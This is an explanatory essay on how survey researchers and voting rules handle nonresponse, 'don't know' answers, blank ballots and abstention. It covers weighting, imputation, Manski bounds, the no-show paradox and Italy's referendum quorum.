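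Converse found that a person's answers two years apart matched about as well as answers four years apart. This counted against another explanation, that people had gradually changed their minds, because answers closer together in time should then have matched better. On a question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity, the data almost perfectly fitted a simple model in which some people never change their view and everyone else answers at random. The model fitted other questions less well. Critics replied that someone with a stable opinion can give different answers to a vague question.

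If Converse is right about the silent, they hold no hidden majority view, and leaving them out of a measure of opinion does no harm, though they may still have a great deal at stake in the decision. Offering a "don't know" option would also make sense, so that people without opinions don't have to make one up.

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, tested that advice with nine experiments in three household surveys. If the option mainly removed random answers, the remaining answers should have been better, but they weren't. The option appealed most to people with the least education. The researchers concluded that it lets people avoid the effort of working out what they think. On this view, many "don't know" answers come from people who could have given a real opinion with a little more thought.

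Those interviews took place around 1990, in person or by telephone. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, ran a similar experiment online with 4,810 Americans and eight policy questions. Half the participants, chosen at random, could answer "don't know". They used that option, or skipped the question, 15% of the time. When asked whether to keep the federal estate tax, 38.5% said they didn't know. One participant, who was asked the question again without the option, wrote to the researchers that the answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

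Among members of the public who took a side, offering a "don't know" option shifted the balance of opinion by only about one point on average, which could be chance. The effect was larger among people who knew little about politics. They split almost evenly on the estate tax when they had to choose, but when they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who still took a side wanted to keep it. This is consistent with some of them having guessed when forced to choose, since random answers pull a group's result towards one half, as the neutral default does. Four other questions moved in the same direction, including abortion and an infrastructure bill, but three did not, among them border security and vaccine mandates. Converse's account thus fits obscure or technical questions best, and the option changed little on several prominent issues.

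The number of people who don't answer is therefore a poor guide to their reasons. About as many people declined to take a side on school integration in 1992 as said "don't know" about the estate tax three decades later. Berinsky's evidence suggests that many in the first group were hiding an opinion, while many in the second probably had none. Organisers can often guess which is more likely by considering whether one of the answers would be embarrassing to give and whether the subject is hard to understand, though both are true of some questions.

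The experiment also showed how easily a survey can conceal that people have no opinion. Participants without a "don't know" button could skip any question, but they did so only 10 times in 19,240. Elkjær and Wlezien conclude that letting people skip questions is not an adequate replacement for the button. Their participants came from a commercial panel. Visitors to an open consultation have less reason to finish and leave many more questions unanswered. The paid raters who help train language models are probably more like the panel members.

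## How do survey researchers adjust for people who did not answer?

Survey researchers don't know what nonrespondents think, so most adjustments assume that nonrespondents resemble some of the people who did answer. The methods differ mainly in which respondents they use for the comparison.

The simplest method, complete-case analysis, deletes every record with a missing answer. For estimating an average, this assumes that people with complete records are like everyone else, which holds if answers are missing completely at random, in Rubin's terms. It also discards a lot of data. If one person in ten skips each of 20 questions, and the skips are independent, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the records remain. In a large vote matrix, where hardly anyone has voted on every statement, almost no records would remain.

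Available-case analysis keeps everyone who answered the question being analyzed. It produced the 70% for proposal A and the 80% for proposal B. It discards less data, but A's figure describes 60 people and B's describes 20, so part of the difference between the figures could come from differences between the two groups.

### Weighting by known traits

Weighting gives more influence to respondents from groups that answered at lower rates. If the 100 people affected by proposal A are 50 renters and 50 homeowners, and more of the renters answered, weighting counts each homeowner's answer more than each renter's.

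| | People | Answered | Agreed | Weight of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 50 | 40 | 32 (80%) | 50/40 = 1.25 |
| Owners | 50 | 20 | 10 (50%) | 50/20 = 2.5 |

Each renter who answered now stands for 1.25 renters, and each owner for 2.5 owners. Weighted support is (32 × 1.25 + 10 × 2.5)/100 = 65%, down from 70%. Assuming that 8 of the 10 silent renters and 15 of the 30 silent owners would have agreed gives the same figure, so weighting also fills in the missing answers, though less visibly. Survey researchers call this method poststratification when the weights come from known population counts, as they do here.

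Uneven weights make a result less stable because a few people have a large influence on it. A common approximation divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 100²/187.5, so the 60 weighted answers give about as much precision as 53 equally weighted ones. That loss is usually acceptable if the weighting removes a bias.

Weighting works only if "respondents mirror non-respondents within weighting categories", according to an earlier review that Dominitz and Manski (2024) quote in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*. Suppose owners who disliked A mostly kept quiet because their tenants might see their names, and only 6 of the 30 silent owners would have agreed. True support is then 42 + 8 + 6 = 56%, so the unweighted 70% is 14 points too high and the weighted 65% is still 9 points too high. Weighting can also increase the error. If 24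 of the silent owners would have agreed, true support is 74%, and the weighted 65% is further off than the unweighted 70%.

Something like the first case may have happened in the 2020 US presidential election. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022), a review for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, found that national polls from the last two weeks overstated Joe Biden's margin over Donald Trump by 3.9 points on average. The overall error was the largest in 40 years. Many pollsters had blamed the errors in 2016 on a failure to weight by education, but 92% of the late state polls in 2020 that described their adjustments did account for education. Weighting by party and by people's 2016 vote didn't fully remove the error either.

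One explanation is that Republicans who agreed to be polled were more willing to vote for Democrats than Republicans who refused. If so, a poll with the right share of Republicans would still be wrong. Clinton and colleagues consider this explanation reasonable, since Trump had told supporters that polls were fake, but they could not test it without knowing how those who refused had voted. Polls may also have misjudged new voters.

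According to AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), the polls' average error on the margin between the two parties fell from 5.3 points in 2020 to 3.3 in 2024, but they understated Republican support for the third presidential election in a row. One reason was that polls under-represented Republicans relative to Democrats within Republican-leaning areas, so getting the mix of areas right would not have fixed the bias. Many pollsters now also adjust for how people voted last time. This can help a great deal because most people vote the same way again, but AAPOR found that the benefit varied with how pollsters measured and used past votes. Organisers of a consultation on a new question can't make this adjustment because they have no past vote to use.

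### When the groups get too small

Adjusting for several traits at once soon produces groups in which nobody answered, leaving no answers to weight. Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) estimates answers for these groups too. The researcher first fits a model that predicts a person's answer from their traits and where they live. The model is "multilevel" because it pulls the estimate for a place with few respondents towards what the overall pattern would predict. The researcher then predicts the answer for every combination of traits, including those with no respondents. Finally, she averages the predictions, weighting each by the number of people in the population with that combination.

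In *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, Metrick and Wang (2026) used MRP to estimate the 2020 and 2024 presidential votes in each of 436 US congressional districts. They divided every district into 120 groups by age, gender, race and education. This produced over 52,000 groups, but there were only 22,061 respondents in 2024, so most groups must have been empty.

MRP makes up for thin data, but its predictions describe what respondents with certain traits say. Like ordinary weighting, it therefore assumes that people with the same traits who did not answer would have answered similarly. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) warns that all the models it presents make this assumption, and that there is abundant evidence against it in online samples. Metrick and Wang could measure the resulting error because they knew the election results. In 2020, the odds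 of a Republican voter appearing in their sample were about 0.6 times those of a Democratic voter. Their uncorrected estimates put the Republican share 16 to 18 points too low on average in both elections. These errors are far larger than those of published polls, partly because the model also pulled strongly Republican districts towards the average. It also ignored the survey's own weights, which would have accounted for about 62% of the imbalance between the parties on the scale they used.

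They worked out the correction that would have fixed the 2020 estimates and applied it unchanged to 2024. The corrected 95% ranges contained the actual result in 98.2% of districts. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll for the 2024 Election*, had similar success with the same survey at state level. The survey's organisers had matched respondents one by one to randomly drawn American adults with similar traits, yet the matched sample typically missed Trump's share of the vote in a state by 13 points. A correction based on the survey's errors in 2016 cut the typical error to 5 points. So a bias that weighting can't remove may still be stable enough to correct, as long as there is an official result to measure it against.

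### Filling in the mean

The crudest form of imputation replaces every missing answer with the average of the answers given. *Measuring adolescent girls' agency*, for example, recoded "don't know" to the sample mean on most of its questions. On the questions about who makes decisions, at most 5.8% of the answers were "don't know", and an analysis of only the complete records gave similar results.

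With more gaps, the method badly understates disagreement. Score agreement with proposal B as 1 and disagreement as 0. The 20 people who answered have an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16. Putting 0.8 in the other 80 cells leaves the average alone, which is an advantage over the neutral default, but it cuts the variance to 0.032. In general, it multiplies the variance by the response rate. The completed table seems to describe a group in which 80 people hold exactly the same fairly favourable view, although nobody who answered holds it. (Polis fills gaps with averages when it maps participants' opinions.)

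The result also looks far too certain. Suppose the 100 people are a random sample from a large city. With 20 real answers, the usual margin of error on B's 80% is about 17.5 points. A program that treats the completed table as 100 real answers will report 3.5 points, a fifth of that margin, which is again the same fraction as the response rate.

### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation fixes the false certainty by filling in each gap several times with plausible answers. In the simplest version for B, the computer first draws a plausible rate of agreement for the people who did not answer. The rate has to vary because 16 out of 20 could easily come from a population in which 70% or 88% agree. The computer then draws 80 answers at that rate, each either "agree" or "disagree", and repeats the whole process to make, say, 20 completed tables. One table might show 74% support and the next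 85%. Each table contains a realistic amount of disagreement, and the differences between tables show how much uncertainty the missing answers add.

The researcher averages the results and adds up two kinds of uncertainty:

total variance = average variance within a table + (1 + 1/*m*) × variance between tables

Here *m* is the number of tables, and the variances are those of the estimated level of support. For B, the variance within a table is 0.16/100 = 0.0016, and the variance between tables is about 0.0064. With many tables, the total is 0.008, the same as the variance of an average of 20 real answers (0.16/20). The margin of error therefore returns to 17.5 points, which correctly reflects that the method has added no information here. The method is more useful when a person's other answers help predict the missing one, because the draws can then take those answers into account.

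*Social capital, parental education and depression and anxiety among young people*, a study in Latin America, used multiple imputation to fill in "I don't know" answers. The researchers made 20 completed datasets using chained equations, which predict the missing answers to each question in turn from the other questions. They also included extra facts in the model, such as age, employment and smartphone ownership, to make the assumption that answers were missing at random more plausible.

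That assumption is still the weak point. If the silent owners in the example above dislike proposal A for reasons the data don't record, all 20 tables will overstate support for it. The tables will still agree with each other about as well as before, so the researcher can't detect the error from the output. The same is true when a language model makes the predictions.

### How would abstainers have voted?

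Political scientists impute votes to abstainers to ask whether an election would have gone differently if more people had voted. *It's a (coarsened exact) match! Non-parametric imputation of European abstainers' vote* (2019) does this for 15 European countries using coarsened exact matching, which first sorts traits into broad bands, such as age groups instead of exact ages. If at least one voter falls into the same bands as an abstainer on every trait, the method imputes the abstainer's vote from the votes of all voters in those bands. Otherwise, the abstainer gets no imputed vote.

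Earlier methods generally simulated full turnout by giving every abstainer a vote, even those quite unlike any voter. Matching assigns votes only to abstainers who resemble voters, so the researchers could simulate several levels of turnout, including levels that might occur under compulsory voting. They found that higher turnout would help social democratic parties, while extreme-left and green parties would lose a substantial part of their support.

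Research on European Parliament elections, where turnout is usually low, suggests something similar. In *Partisan consequences of low turnout at elections to the European Parliament*, Remer-Bellew, Bernhagen and Rose simulated how nonvoters in 2009 and 2014 would have voted, and concluded that left-leaning and moderate parties would have gained from their votes.

All these simulations assume that an abstainer would vote like a voter with the same recorded traits, even though one voted and the other did not. If an abstainer stayed at home because no party appealed to her, her counterpart's vote is a poor guess at how she would have voted. Researchers can instead ask abstainers which party they would have chosen, and *To Ask or To Simulate* compares the two approaches for the 2009 European elections. But the abstainers most hostile to politics may also refuse the survey, and those who do answer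 are describing a choice they never had to make.

### Bounds that assume nothing

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should first report what the data show without any assumption about the silent. If a share *r* of people answered and a share *p* of those agreed, support is lowest if all the silent are opposed and highest if they all agree:

*rp* ≤ support ≤ *rp* + (1 − *r*)

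As in the earlier table, A could have anywhere from 42% to 82% support, and B from 16% to 96%. The width of each range is the share of people who are silent. Because the ranges overlap, the data alone don't show which proposal has more support. They also don't show whether either has a majority.

A very high response rate would settle both questions. If 70% of respondents agree with A, it is certain to have a majority once about 72% of people have answered. If 80% of respondents continued to agree with B and 70% with A, the organisers would need answers from about 91% of people on both proposals to be sure that B beats A.

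Collecting more answers from the same kind of people doesn't narrow the bounds if the response rate stays the same. Weighting doesn't narrow them either. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that a single estimate nearly always needs untestable assumptions about the missing data, whereas bounds do not. Dominitz and Manski call weighting and imputation "useless" for someone who knows nothing about the people who didn't respond. Someone with relevant knowledge can state it as an assumption, but the result then depends on that assumption.

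Dominitz and Manski also offer perhaps the best argument for the neutral default. If a pollster must publish one number and knows nothing about the people who did not answer, they recommend the middle of the possible range, because it minimizes the largest possible error. For A and B, the midpoints are 62% and 56%, the same as counting each missing answer as one half. These can be wrong by at most 20 and 40 points, while the plain averages of 70% and 80% could be wrong by as much as 28 and 64.

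But this argument justifies the midpoint only if it is reported with its margin, so the organisers would have to publish 62% ± 20 for A and 56% ± 40 for B. Those margins are too wide to conclude that A had won. A system that records silence as zero and then ranks the averages is using Dominitz and Manski's midpoint without the margin.

The margins can be extremely wide. In the summer of 2024, pollsters for the *New York Times* and Siena College called more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose Trump or Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Dominitz and Manski's version is 50.1% ± 49.3 points. This greatly understates how accurate polls can be. AAPOR found that late 2024 polls missed the margin between the candidates by an average of 3.3 points, which means an error of less than two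 points on each candidate's share. Pollsters' assumptions clearly contain real knowledge, gained by checking polls against many elections. The bounds show how much of a poll's accuracy comes from that knowledge, and organisers of a consultation have far less of it.

### Sensitivity analysis

Researchers can use sensitivity analysis, which lets the silent differ from respondents by a limited amount and checks whether the conclusion still holds. This is a middle course between assuming that the two groups are alike and assuming nothing about the silent. For the New York Times poll, Dominitz and Manski first supposed that between 30% and 70% of the silent preferred Trump, since about two-thirds of voters identify with a party and split almost evenly between the two. The margin of error fell to 19.7 points, from 49.3 with no assumption about the silent. They then supposed that the silent were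 up to 10 points less favourable to Trump than respondents were, because supporters of a trailing candidate may be less willing to answer. That put Trump's estimated support at 49.5% ± 5.1 points, which turned his apparent lead into a toss-up.

The same approach gives clearer answers for A and B.

| Assumption about the silent | Support for A | Support for B | Which leads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as respondents | 70% | 80% | B |
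| Within 5 points of respondents | 68–72% | 76–84% | B |
| Within 10 points of respondents | 66–74% | 72–88% | Unclear |
| Between 30% and 70% agree | 54–70% | 40–72% | Unclear |
| No assumption | 42–82% | 16–96% | Unclear |

The tipping point is a little over 8 points. If the silent differ from respondents by less than that on both proposals, B leads whichever way they lean. If the silent like both proposals less than respondents do, by the same amount, B stays ahead until the difference reaches 25 points, when the two tie at 60%. The organisers can then discuss whether it is plausible that people who ignored B like it 25 points less than people who answered.

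*Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) compares eager with reluctant respondents in a large American survey and assumes that people who never responded differ from the eager ones in the same direction as the reluctant ones, but by more. The correction substantially lowered estimates of life satisfaction and the importance of religion, but barely changed those for trust in the media or views on the death penalty. Reluctant respondents did eventually answer, so they may be a poor guide to people who never would. Still, the results suggest that a single correction won't suit every question in a survey.

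*Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (Hartman and Huang, 2022) estimates how much bias could come from a trait that the weights leave out, and provides benchmarks for judging how large that bias might be. In the example with renters and owners, a researcher might ask whether an unrecorded trait would have to matter more than home ownership for A to lose its majority.

An analysis that assumes answers are missing at random can be more accurate than one that doesn't, so it is risky to run just one of each and trust the second because it sounds more cautious. For example, in 1990, a month before Slovenians voted on independence from Yugoslavia, the government had questions about the vote added to a survey of 2,074 people. Anyone who stayed at home would count as a "no", so the researchers had to predict what share would both turn out and vote for independence. *Formal and Informal Model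 Selection with Incomplete Data* (2008) collects the estimates. Using only the complete records gave 92.8%, and a model in which the answers were not missing at random gave 78.2%. The actual result was 88.5%, and an analysis that assumed the answers were missing at random came closest.

*Itemwise conditionally independent nonresponse modeling for incomplete multivariate data* (2016) tries different assumptions about how likely opponents of independence were, compared with supporters, to say "don't know", and checks the resulting estimates against the result of the vote. The comparison suggested that opponents were much less likely to say it, perhaps because they held firmer views. One might have expected the opposite, since opposing independence was unpopular and "don't know" would have let opponents hide their view. This reading depends on the model, and nobody could have checked it before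 the vote. *Sensitivity analysis for incomplete contingency tables* uses the same survey to argue that comparing a few plausible models can mislead, and that researchers should report a whole range of estimates. It separates imprecision, which comes from having a limited sample, from ignorance, which comes from the missing answers and which a larger sample does not reduce.

### What to do with "don't know"

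Survey researchers have no agreed treatment for people who answer "don't know". *Evaluating the reliability of the Attitudes to Randomized Trial Questionnaire (ARTQ)* treats the answer as missing in its main analysis and as a separate category in a check. *Reported infant safety information and perinatal service engagement among birth partners* counts "unsure" as "no", because a parent who is unsure about safety information may in practice be no better off than one who never received it. When the researchers counted "unsure" as missing instead, their main findings held. Their reasoning suits a question about information, but it would make little sense for a question about opinion, where being unsure isn't mild opposition.

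Recoding "don't know" to the midpoint has the weakest support as a description of what people think. Wetzelhütter, in *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior*, randomly gave 1,282 Austrian students one of four answer scales, with or without a middle option and with or without "don't know". Adding a middle option reduced the share who answered "don't know" by only one to three points, when it should have drawn many more of them away if "don't know" were a substitute for a middling opinion. Adding "don't know" to a scale that already had a middle option cut the share of middle answers by 7 to 17 points, so some students had been choosing the middle because no other option suited them better.

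*Middle alternatives revisited* used a follow-up question in Britain to measure how often a middle answer hides a lack of opinion on the European Commission, nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Depending on the topic, 69% to 84% of the people who chose "neither" had no opinion, and only 13% to 26% were really neutral. The researchers deliberately chose obscure topics, so the share with no opinion would probably be lower on familiar ones.

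Treating all these answers as neutral also affected conclusions about which groups held which views. Men and people interested in politics appeared significantly more positive about the European Commission, but these differences were no longer significant once *Middle alternatives revisited* moved the hidden "don't knows" out of the middle, partly because fewer usable answers remained.

Unlike Wetzelhütter, the British researchers found that offering an explicit "don't know" did not change the number of "neither" answers. The wording may explain the difference, because "neither agree nor disagree" is true of someone with no opinion, whereas Wetzelhütter's scales marked the middle with an emoji or left it unlabeled. Methodologists also disagree about whether to offer "don't know". *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, reports that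 many researchers think the option makes data less complete and less valid, but that studies conflict on whether it affects quality.

Researchers agree more about asking again. The British researchers recommend keeping a midpoint for people who really are neutral and asking those who choose it what they meant. Wetzelhütter advises testing a questionnaire beforehand to learn why people choose the middle, and keeping "don't know" when many respondents are likely to be unfamiliar with the topic. Denman and colleagues would rather encourage people who first answer "don't know" to use the scale than recode their answers afterwards. Whatever the researcher decides, "don't know" needs its own code in the stored data so that analysts can later drop it, recode it or impute an answer. If someone saves it as a midpoint, analysts cannot tell it apart from a neutral opinion.

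## How do voting rules treat abstentions and blank ballots?

An election has to produce a result from the ballots cast, so its rules must specify in advance what happens when someone doesn't vote, submits a blank ballot or ranks only some of the options. Survey researchers adjust for missing answers afterwards, and respondents rarely know about it. But voters can read the rules beforehand, and some rules give them a reason to abstain or leave some or all of their ballot blank.

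### Absent, blank and ineligible voters

Laraki and Varloot (2023), in *Grading and ranking a large number of candidates*, study votes in which people grade options, say from 1 to 5, and hardly anyone grades them all. They use three symbols for a missing grade: ∅ means the voter had no right to grade the candidate, ∘ means she had the right but did not vote, and ⊗ means she cast a blank vote. Most systems drop both blank and absent votes. Laraki and Varloot consider this legitimate, but they set out rules for organisers who want to distinguish the two.

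In a political election, a blank vote is often a protest. A French party wanted "blank" to count as a candidate, so that if it won, the election would start again with new candidates. People can also protest by not voting. Eaves describes a motion that offers only A or B when everyone wants C, in which case the sensible response may be for nobody to vote.

A voter who can give grades has less need to cast a blank ballot in protest, because she can give a candidate she dislikes a terrible grade. Laraki and Varloot therefore interpret a blank vote as a request to be left out. A referee for a scientific conference might cast one because she has a conflict of interest or doesn't know the field. Under their rule for blank votes, the result must be the same as if she had never had the right to grade that paper. The rule only lets voters give up this right, so someone who lacks it can't gain it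 by voting.

A voting method can treat absent voters under two possible rules. Under "who is silent is ignored", a candidate's grade must be the same as if the absent voter did not exist. Under "who is silent consents", the grade must stay the same if the absent voter instead votes for the outcome, because someone who stays away is taken to have entrusted the decision to the people who vote. A single method can satisfy both rules. For example, if three people give grades of 2, 3 and 5, the median is 3, and it stays at 3 whether a fourth person is ignored or votes 3.

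The difference between blank and absent votes matters most when a system fills in missing grades. Laraki and Varloot propose methods that give a blank or ineligible voter a proxy grade, such as the average of the grades she gave to other candidates. This can reduce the unfairness of drawing an unusually generous or severe jury. Under "who is silent is ignored", an absent voter gets no proxy because she hasn't signalled that she would accept one. Oddly, a referee who asked to be left out may still influence the result, even though one who never turned up does not.

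Proxies can also outweigh the grades people gave. Suppose one referee gives a paper a 5 and two others cast blank votes, which the system replaces with proxies of 2 and 3. The median is then 3, although the only person who graded the paper gave it a 5. Laraki and Varloot prove that methods of this kind always return a unanimous grade only if they use no proxies.

Organisers can avoid much of this guesswork by deciding at random who grades what. LaPrimaire.org, an initiative to nominate a citizen for the 2017 French presidential election, asked each voter to grade five randomly chosen candidates from its 12 finalists. Between 4,372 and 4,513 people graded each finalist. Most of the missing grades were therefore missing completely at random, in Rubin's terms.

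### What "silent consent" proves

Laraki and Varloot also link silent consent to people's incentives to vote. A method satisfies *participation* if not voting can never bring a candidate's grade closer to the one a voter thinks is right. It is *strategy-proof* if giving a false grade can never do this. The median is strategy-proof, but the average is not, because someone who thinks a hotel deserves a 3 may give it a 1 to pull an average of 4 down toward 3.

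For strategy-proof methods, silent consent and participation are equivalent, provided that voters may give any grade that can be an outcome. To see why participation implies silent consent, suppose a method satisfies participation and gives a candidate a grade of 3 when one voter, Dana, is absent. If a vote of 3 from Dana moved the grade to 4, she would do better to stay away whenever 3 was her honest opinion. Participation rules this out, so a vote equal to the current grade must leave it unchanged, as silent consent requires.

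Suppose a strategy-proof method satisfies silent consent. Dana thinks the candidate deserves a 1, and without her vote the grade is 3. If her honest vote raised the grade to 4, she could vote 3 instead, and silent consent would keep it at 3. Voters can't gain by lying under a strategy-proof method, so her honest vote can't raise the grade. The proviso matters because if voters may give only whole numbers and the outcome is 3.5, nobody can vote for the outcome.

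Methods that fail both tests can look sensible. A review site that is cautious about hotels with few reviews might publish the lowest grade if there are three or fewer, and the higher of the two middle grades if there are four. A hotel with grades of 2, 4 and 5 gets a 2. If a fourth guest gives it a 1, the published grade rises to 4, so that guest would have done better not to submit a grade. Publishing the lower of the two middle grades would solve the problem, because the result would stay at 2. In general, when one more grade arrives, the site must take the result from the same place in the ordered list or from one place higher.

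Organisers can use the theorem to tell when nobody has a tactical reason to withhold a grade, which removes one possible explanation for silence. The theorem doesn't show that absent people accept the result. The median of ten grades in a city of a million satisfies silent consent even if nobody else has heard of the vote. The property also concerns only one absent person at a time and assumes that she would vote for whatever the others chose. If the other 999,990 people gave their own grades, the median could end up anywhere on the scale. The median also satisfies "who is silent is ignored", so organisers could describe the same calculation as ignoring absent people or as having their consent.

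Organisers couldn't claim even that people abstained without meeting Eaves's condition that everyone knew they could vote and decided not to. The theorem doesn't address the moral question of whether informed silence amounts to consent.

People who do trust others to decide can make that explicit under liquid democracy, which Christoff and Grossi (2018) analyse in *Liquid Democracy*. On each issue, a person either votes or delegates her vote to someone else, who may pass it on again, so nobody has to infer trust from silence. But if three people delegate to one another in a circle, nobody casts their votes, and all three abstain even though they wanted a say.

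### When voting makes the result worse

Participation is harder to guarantee when people rank options instead of grading them. In 1983, Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams showed that it can fail under the single transferable vote (STV). When choosing one winner, STV eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, transfers its ballots to each voter's next choice, and repeats this until one option has a majority. Suppose 11 residents are choosing what to build.

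| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Park | Library | Gym |
| 3 | Library | Gym | Park |
| 4 | Gym | Library | Park |

If everyone votes, the library has the fewest first choices and drops out. Its three votes go to the gym, which beats the park by 7 to 4. The gym is the last choice of all four park supporters. If two of them stay at home, the park has only two first choices and drops out instead. Its two votes go to the library, which beats the gym by 5 to 4. The two residents who stayed away get their second choice instead of their third.

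Fishburn and Brams called this the no-show paradox. An analyst who recorded the two missing ballots as neutral would be wrong, because both residents had a complete ranking and got a better result by not voting.

The library would have beaten either rival 7 to 4 head to head, so STV may seem to be at fault for eliminating it. An option that beats every other one head to head is called a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet rule always chooses such an option if there is one, so it would pick the library whether or not the two residents stayed at home.

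Some elections have no Condorcet winner, because majorities can prefer the park to the library, the library to the gym and the gym to the park. Such cycles make the no-show paradox possible. Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, proved that with at least four options and 25 voters, every Condorcet rule produces the paradox for some combination of ballots.

Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, cut the number of voters needed to prove the paradox unavoidable for Condorcet rules to 12 and showed that it can't go lower. They wrote the requirements for a paradox-free Condorcet rule as a large logical formula and ran a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make such a formula true. No such rule exists for 12 voters, and the solver's output led to a proof that people can check by hand. For 11 voters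 and four options, the solver found a rule that works. It almost always agrees with maximin, a Condorcet rule that picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad.

Under maximin, a voter can get a worse result by voting than by abstaining, even with only seven voters and four options. The proof starts with six voters whose preferences are symmetrical in a particular way. Whichever option wins among the six, there is a possible seventh voter whose ballot would replace it with an option she likes less. With three options, maximin with a fixed way of breaking ties avoids this paradox. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, prove that any Condorcet rule that avoids the paradox in this case must choose from among maximin's winners, provided that doubling every ballot leaves the rule's result unchanged.

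Letting voters say that they are indifferent doesn't solve the problem. Duddy (2014), in *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes*, shows that when ballots allow ties and there are four or more options, every Condorcet rule sometimes makes an option lose because a voter added a ballot ranking it first, and sometimes makes an option win because a voter added a ballot ranking it last.

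These theorems show that the paradox can occur, but not how often it does. To exploit it, voters would need a good idea of how everyone else would vote. The paradox is therefore unlikely to be a reason for silence in a consultation where people can't see each other's answers.

### Quorums

Turnout quorums give people a much more obvious reason to stay away. Suppose 100 people may vote on a proposal, and the result is valid only if at least 50 of them do. If 45 vote yes and 4 vote no, the proposal fails because only 49 people have voted. If two more opponents vote, they bring turnout to 51 and the proposal passes, 45 to 6.

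With 45 supporters, the proposal passes if between 5 and 44 people vote no, and otherwise fails. So 40 opponents would lose if they all voted but win if they all stayed home. A boycott also weakens ballot secrecy, because anyone who goes to the polling station reveals that she is probably a supporter.

Requiring a minimum number of yes votes avoids both problems. The table compares three rules, the first two of which also require more yes votes than no votes. Its last two rows show proposals A and B from the running example.

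| Yes | No | Silent | At least 50 people vote | At least 40 vote yes | More than half of all 100 vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 4 | 51 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 45 | 6 | 49 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 30 | 25 | 45 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 42 (A) | 18 | 40 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 16 (B) | 4 | 80 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If a proposal needs 40 yes votes, a no vote can never help it, so opponents have no tactical reason to stay home. The rule still prevents a few enthusiasts from deciding for everyone. Its drawback is that not voting has the same effect as voting no whenever supporters fall short of 40. The proposal in the third row fails even though most of the people who voted wanted it.

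The last column requires a majority of members, so silence always has the same effect as a no. An ordinary vote requires a majority of votes cast, so silence has no effect and both A and B would pass.

A group can also abstain. The rules that Christoff and Grossi study set one quota for accepting a proposal and another for rejecting it, and the group has no position if neither quota is met. If accepting or rejecting A required a majority of all 100 people, neither the 42 who agree nor the 18 who disagree would be enough. Organisers would describe opinion more accurately by recording "no decision" than by announcing that the group had rejected A.

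### Italy's turnout rule

Article 75 of Italy's constitution sets two conditions for repealing a law by referendum, according to a dossier from the interior ministry (Ministero dell'Interno, 2026). A majority of eligible voters must take part, and a majority of the valid votes must be in favour. Blank and spoiled ballots count towards turnout but not as valid votes, so a blank ballot can help a repeal to pass by helping to meet the turnout requirement.

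In Italy's June 2025 referendums, people who went to a polling station but refused the ballot paper did not count as voters, according to a ministry circular quoted by the Italian news site La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana. Someone who put an unmarked paper in the box would have counted. The referendums asked four questions about labour law and one about making it easier to become a citizen. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, who had encouraged a boycott, visited a polling station but did not cast a ballot, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2025) reported.

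The official turnout was between 29.8% and 29.9% on all five questions, so all five failed. Early reports gave 30.6% because they did not yet include Italians voting abroad (Gagliardi, 2025, *Referendum without quorum, 30% turnout*). The share of valid votes in favour was 87.6% on the first labour question and 65.3% on the citizenship question.

Leaving aside blank and spoiled ballots, about 26% of eligible voters voted yes on the first labour question and 4% voted no. Reaching the quorum required roughly another 20%. If that many more opponents had voted no, the repeal would have passed by about 26% to 24%. Staying at home was therefore safer for opponents, although they would have won if just over two points more had also voted no. Opponents didn't need a boycott on the citizenship question, because only about 20% of eligible voters voted yes. If enough opponents had turned out to meet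 the quorum, they would have won by about 30% to 20%.

Many of the 70% who didn't vote were probably not boycotting. *Referendum 2025* (2025), an analysis by the Italian research institute Istituto Cattaneo, observes that past turnout and polls had made it clear that the quorum was out of reach, and mentions Italy's "chronic abstainers". According to the ministry's figures, Italy held repeal referendums on ten occasions from 1997 to 2025, and only those in 2011 reached the quorum. A boycott can succeed with modest support because the boycotters' abstentions are added to those of people who rarely vote.

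Two older votes show how much the result can depend on whether opponents turn out. In April 1999, a proposal to change the election law won 91.5% of valid votes at a turnout of 49.6%. At most 45% of the electorate voted yes and 4% voted no, almost exactly as in the example above, and the proposal failed. In June 1995, a proposal to privatise the state broadcaster RAI won 54.9% of valid votes at a turnout of 57.4%. It passed, although at most 32% of the electorate voted yes.

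Italy has no quorum for referendums on constitutional reforms. In 2001, a reform passed with 64.2% in favour at a turnout of 34.1%, so no more than 22% of the electorate approved it. Parliament has to approve such reforms twice before they go to a referendum, which is another safeguard against a small minority. Three days after the 2025 vote, the Italian Senate bill *Modifica all'articolo 75 della Costituzione in materia di quorum* (Maiorino, Cataldi and Gaudiano, 2025) proposed changing the quorum for repeal referendums, citing the steady fall in turnout. As fewer people vote in general, a fixed quorum becomes harder to reach and a boycott becomes easier.

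### Ballots that rank only some options

A voter can also rank some options and leave others unranked. The Borda count, a common way to score rankings, gives points for each place. With four options, a voter's first choice gets 3 points, her second 2, her third 1 and her last 0. Complete ballots never produce the no-show paradox under this method, because each one gives more points to the options the voter prefers. The difficulty is deciding what to do with the points that an incomplete ballot leaves unassigned.

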